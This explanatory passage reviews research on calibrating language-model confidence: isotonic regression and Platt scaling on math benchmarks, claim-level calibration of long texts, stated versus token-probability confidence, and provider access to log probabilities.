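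**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled answers by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring group is less accurate. Suppose four equal groups with scores of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 have accuracies of 40%, 60%, 50% and 80%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so they are merged, and the corrected confidences are 0.40, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.80. The method can fit a rising curve of any shape, but it needs enough data to avoid fitting chance differences.

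Both methods helped when the labelled and new problems came from the same test. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, the answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.622. Isotonic regression cut it to 0.064, and a fitted temperature cut it to 0.091. (Ma and colleagues call the second method Platt scaling, but for answer tokens it fits only a single temperature.) Isotonic regression beat the temperature in all 15 combinations of model and test. For P(True), the two methods were about equally good, though for Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, isotonic regression raised the ECE from 0.055 to 0.076.

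Recalibration can lower a score's ECE without making the score useful. For DeepSeek-R1 8B on GSM8K, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of P(True) from 0.315 to 0.016, with a slope of a = 0.054 and an intercept of b = 0.46. If the scaling was applied to the log odds, as is usual, these values turn a P(True) of 0.50 into 0.61 and one of 0.99 into 0.67. The model was right 65% of the time, so the correction mostly replaced its scores with its average accuracy. For Qwen3 4B on SVAMP, the fitted a was even negative, meaning a higher P(True) led to a lower confidence. The model got 94% of those problems right, so the data used for the fit probably included very few wrong answers.

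Fifty labelled examples were enough to substantially improve the answer-token scores of Llama 3.1 8B. The model needed fewer on GSMHard than on the two easier tests. At an accuracy of 82%, as on GSM8K, 50 answers contain about nine mistakes, while at 35% they contain about 32, and the mistakes show how overconfident the model is. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing a labelled set that includes more mistakes. Unless the fit gives the extra mistakes less weight, the corrected confidences will then be too low.

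The corrections often failed on other tests or models. Ma and colleagues fitted them to the answer tokens of Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 4B, then applied them elsewhere unchanged. The table gives approximate ECEs, calculated by adding the reported changes in ECE to the uncorrected values.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Uncorrected | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
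| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A correction fitted on easy problems lowers confidence slightly, which reduces overconfidence on hard problems but leaves most of it. If the correction is fitted on hard problems, it usually lowers confidence too much on easy ones.

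The ECE of 0.82 roughly equals Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, as we would expect if all its confidences had fallen to nearly zero. Qwen gives its answer tokens probabilities so close to 1 that calibrating them takes a temperature of 3.9, compared with only 1.8 for Llama. At 3.9, Llama's probability probably spreads over much of its large vocabulary. The apparent success in the last row may have the same cause. Llama answers only 35% of GSMHard correctly, so near-zero confidences produce a smaller calibration error there.

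The Platt scaling correction depends heavily on the questions. With the two numbers fitted for Llama 3.1 8B, a P(True) of 0.95 becomes 0.88 on GSM8K but 0.48 on GSMHard. Under the rule that requires 0.8, the system should accept the GSM8K answer and reject the GSMHard one. A company therefore needs labelled examples from its own model and its own mix of questions, and new ones when either changes.

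### Scoring long texts claim by claim

A biography may contain 20 correct statements and three false ones, so a single probability that it is "right" has little meaning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, instead split a text into atomic claims, which are single statements that a reader can understand without the rest of the text. The model is calibrated at this level if claims with a confidence of 0.8 are true 80% of the time. A system could then delete or flag the doubtful claims and keep the others.

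In their experiments, GPT-4o split each response into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. The team compared several ways to assign a confidence to each claim, including these three:

- the share of other sampled responses that support the claim
- P(True) for the claim on its own
- a rating from 0 to 10 that the model states in words

A claim's score depends on how samples that don't mention it are counted. Suppose that, of 20 other sampled biographies, six support a date of birth, two give a different date and 12 don't mention it. The share that support the claim is 6/20, or 0.30. Excluding the 12 that don't mention it raises the share to 6/8, or 0.75. The second method did worse in almost every test, even though it seems fairer to minor details. One possible reason is that models tend to leave out facts when their uncertainty is high.

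The table covers biographies, LongFact (questions on 38 topics) and WildHallu (people and things that users asked chatbots about).

| Model | Questions | ECE: samples | ECE: P(True) | ECE: rating | AUROC: samples | AUROC: P(True) | AUROC: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Biographies | 0.100 | 0.326 | 0.268 | 0.831 | 0.745 | 0.711 |
| | LongFact | 0.085 | 0.143 | 0.035 | 0.773 | 0.698 | 0.669 |
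| | WildHallu | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.053 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.798 |
| Mistral 7B | Biographies | 0.137 | 0.302 | 0.445 | 0.819 | 0.752 | 0.650 |
| | LongFact | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.100 | 0.801 | 0.666 | 0.679 |
| | WildHallu | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.197 | 0.813 | 0.751 | 0.681 |
| Qwen2 7B | Biographies | 0.109 | 0.293 | 0.415 | 0.838 | 0.755 | 0.642 |
| | LongFact | 0.063 | 0.161 | 0.035 | 0.819 | 0.747 | 0.626 |
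| | WildHallu | 0.095 | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.704 |

The share of supporting samples ranked claims best in every row, and its ECE varied least, from 0.06 to 0.14. Combining it with a score from the model's own judgement improved calibration further, but combining two scores of the same kind helped little.

Calibration generally looked better when Zhang and colleagues averaged the claim scores into one score per response. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, the ECE of the sample-based score fell from 0.100 to 0.056. Errors in different claims can cancel in the average, as they can when answers are pooled in one bin, so response scores can be well calibrated even when claim scores are badly calibrated.

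Calibrated probabilities for individual claims do not determine how likely a whole text is to be free of errors, because errors can cluster across claims, as they do across tokens. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name gets many claims in a biography wrong.

### Stated confidence

The ratings in the table are an example of verbalised confidence, confidence that the model expresses in its text. They had a lower ECE than P(True) in seven of the nine rows, but P(True) had a higher AUROC in seven of the nine. These results suggest that token probabilities are better for separating true claims from false ones, while stated ratings are more often close to the actual accuracy.

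The advantage in ECE depends on the dataset, though. Qwen2 7B's ratings had an ECE of 0.035 on LongFact and 0.415 on biographies. This is probably because the model gives high ratings everywhere, which match its accuracy on LongFact but not on the harder biographies. Its AUROC on LongFact was only 0.626, so the low ECE there did not come from telling true claims from false ones especially well.

Stated numbers are also coarse. A scale from 0 to 10 has only 11 values, so many right and wrong claims get the same score, and a threshold can't separate them. Asking for more digits may not help. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Truncated probability value returned by GPT4.1*, a user who asked for ten decimal places got values such as 0.96, 0.2 and 0.3. This is a single report, but it agrees with Müller and colleagues' finding that models mostly state the same few high values.

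Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that stated confidence depends on how the model is prompted for it. It also reflects two abilities, having information about one's own reliability and putting it into words, and a model may have the first without the second. They still want researchers to test stated confidence separately, because users and most programs that act on a model's output get only the text. People also respond to hedging and refusals, which are harder to score than a number.

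Developers rarely publish the information a user would need to choose between these signals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense examined the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For every family, the reports give results on dozens of benchmarks but not on calibration, which the 2023 GPT-4 report included.

### Access to token probabilities

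Token-based methods require access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of them. For commercial models, access depends on the provider and, increasingly, on whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

*Using logprobs* (2023), a guide OpenAI has since archived, describes how developers could request the log probability of every output token and of up to five alternatives at each position. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support log probabilities. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

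Even with reasoning off, access has been unreliable. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All returned the log probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without the alternatives, a user can't divide a letter's probability by the total for all the letters.

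The loss may matter less for reasoning models, because the probability of an answer token after written reasoning is often close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Users can still ask for a stated confidence or measure how often repeated answers to the same question agree.

OpenAI now also sells probabilities for fixed sets of answers through a separate product, the Decisions API. It is built on GPT-6 Luna and became generally available on October 22, 2026. A developer supplies a text or image and a question, and the API returns the probability that a condition is true, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale. Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0.

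The first type of answer resembles P(True) and can be used directly in the threshold rule if the probabilities are calibrated for the user's cases. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports that Box, which stores business documents, uses the service to route them and sends lower-confidence cases to human reviewers. Box's evaluation on 30 insurance certificates found the service as accurate as OpenAI's general interface and about five times as fast. Thirty cases are too few to test a threshold, because at 95% accuracy they would contain only one or two mistakes.
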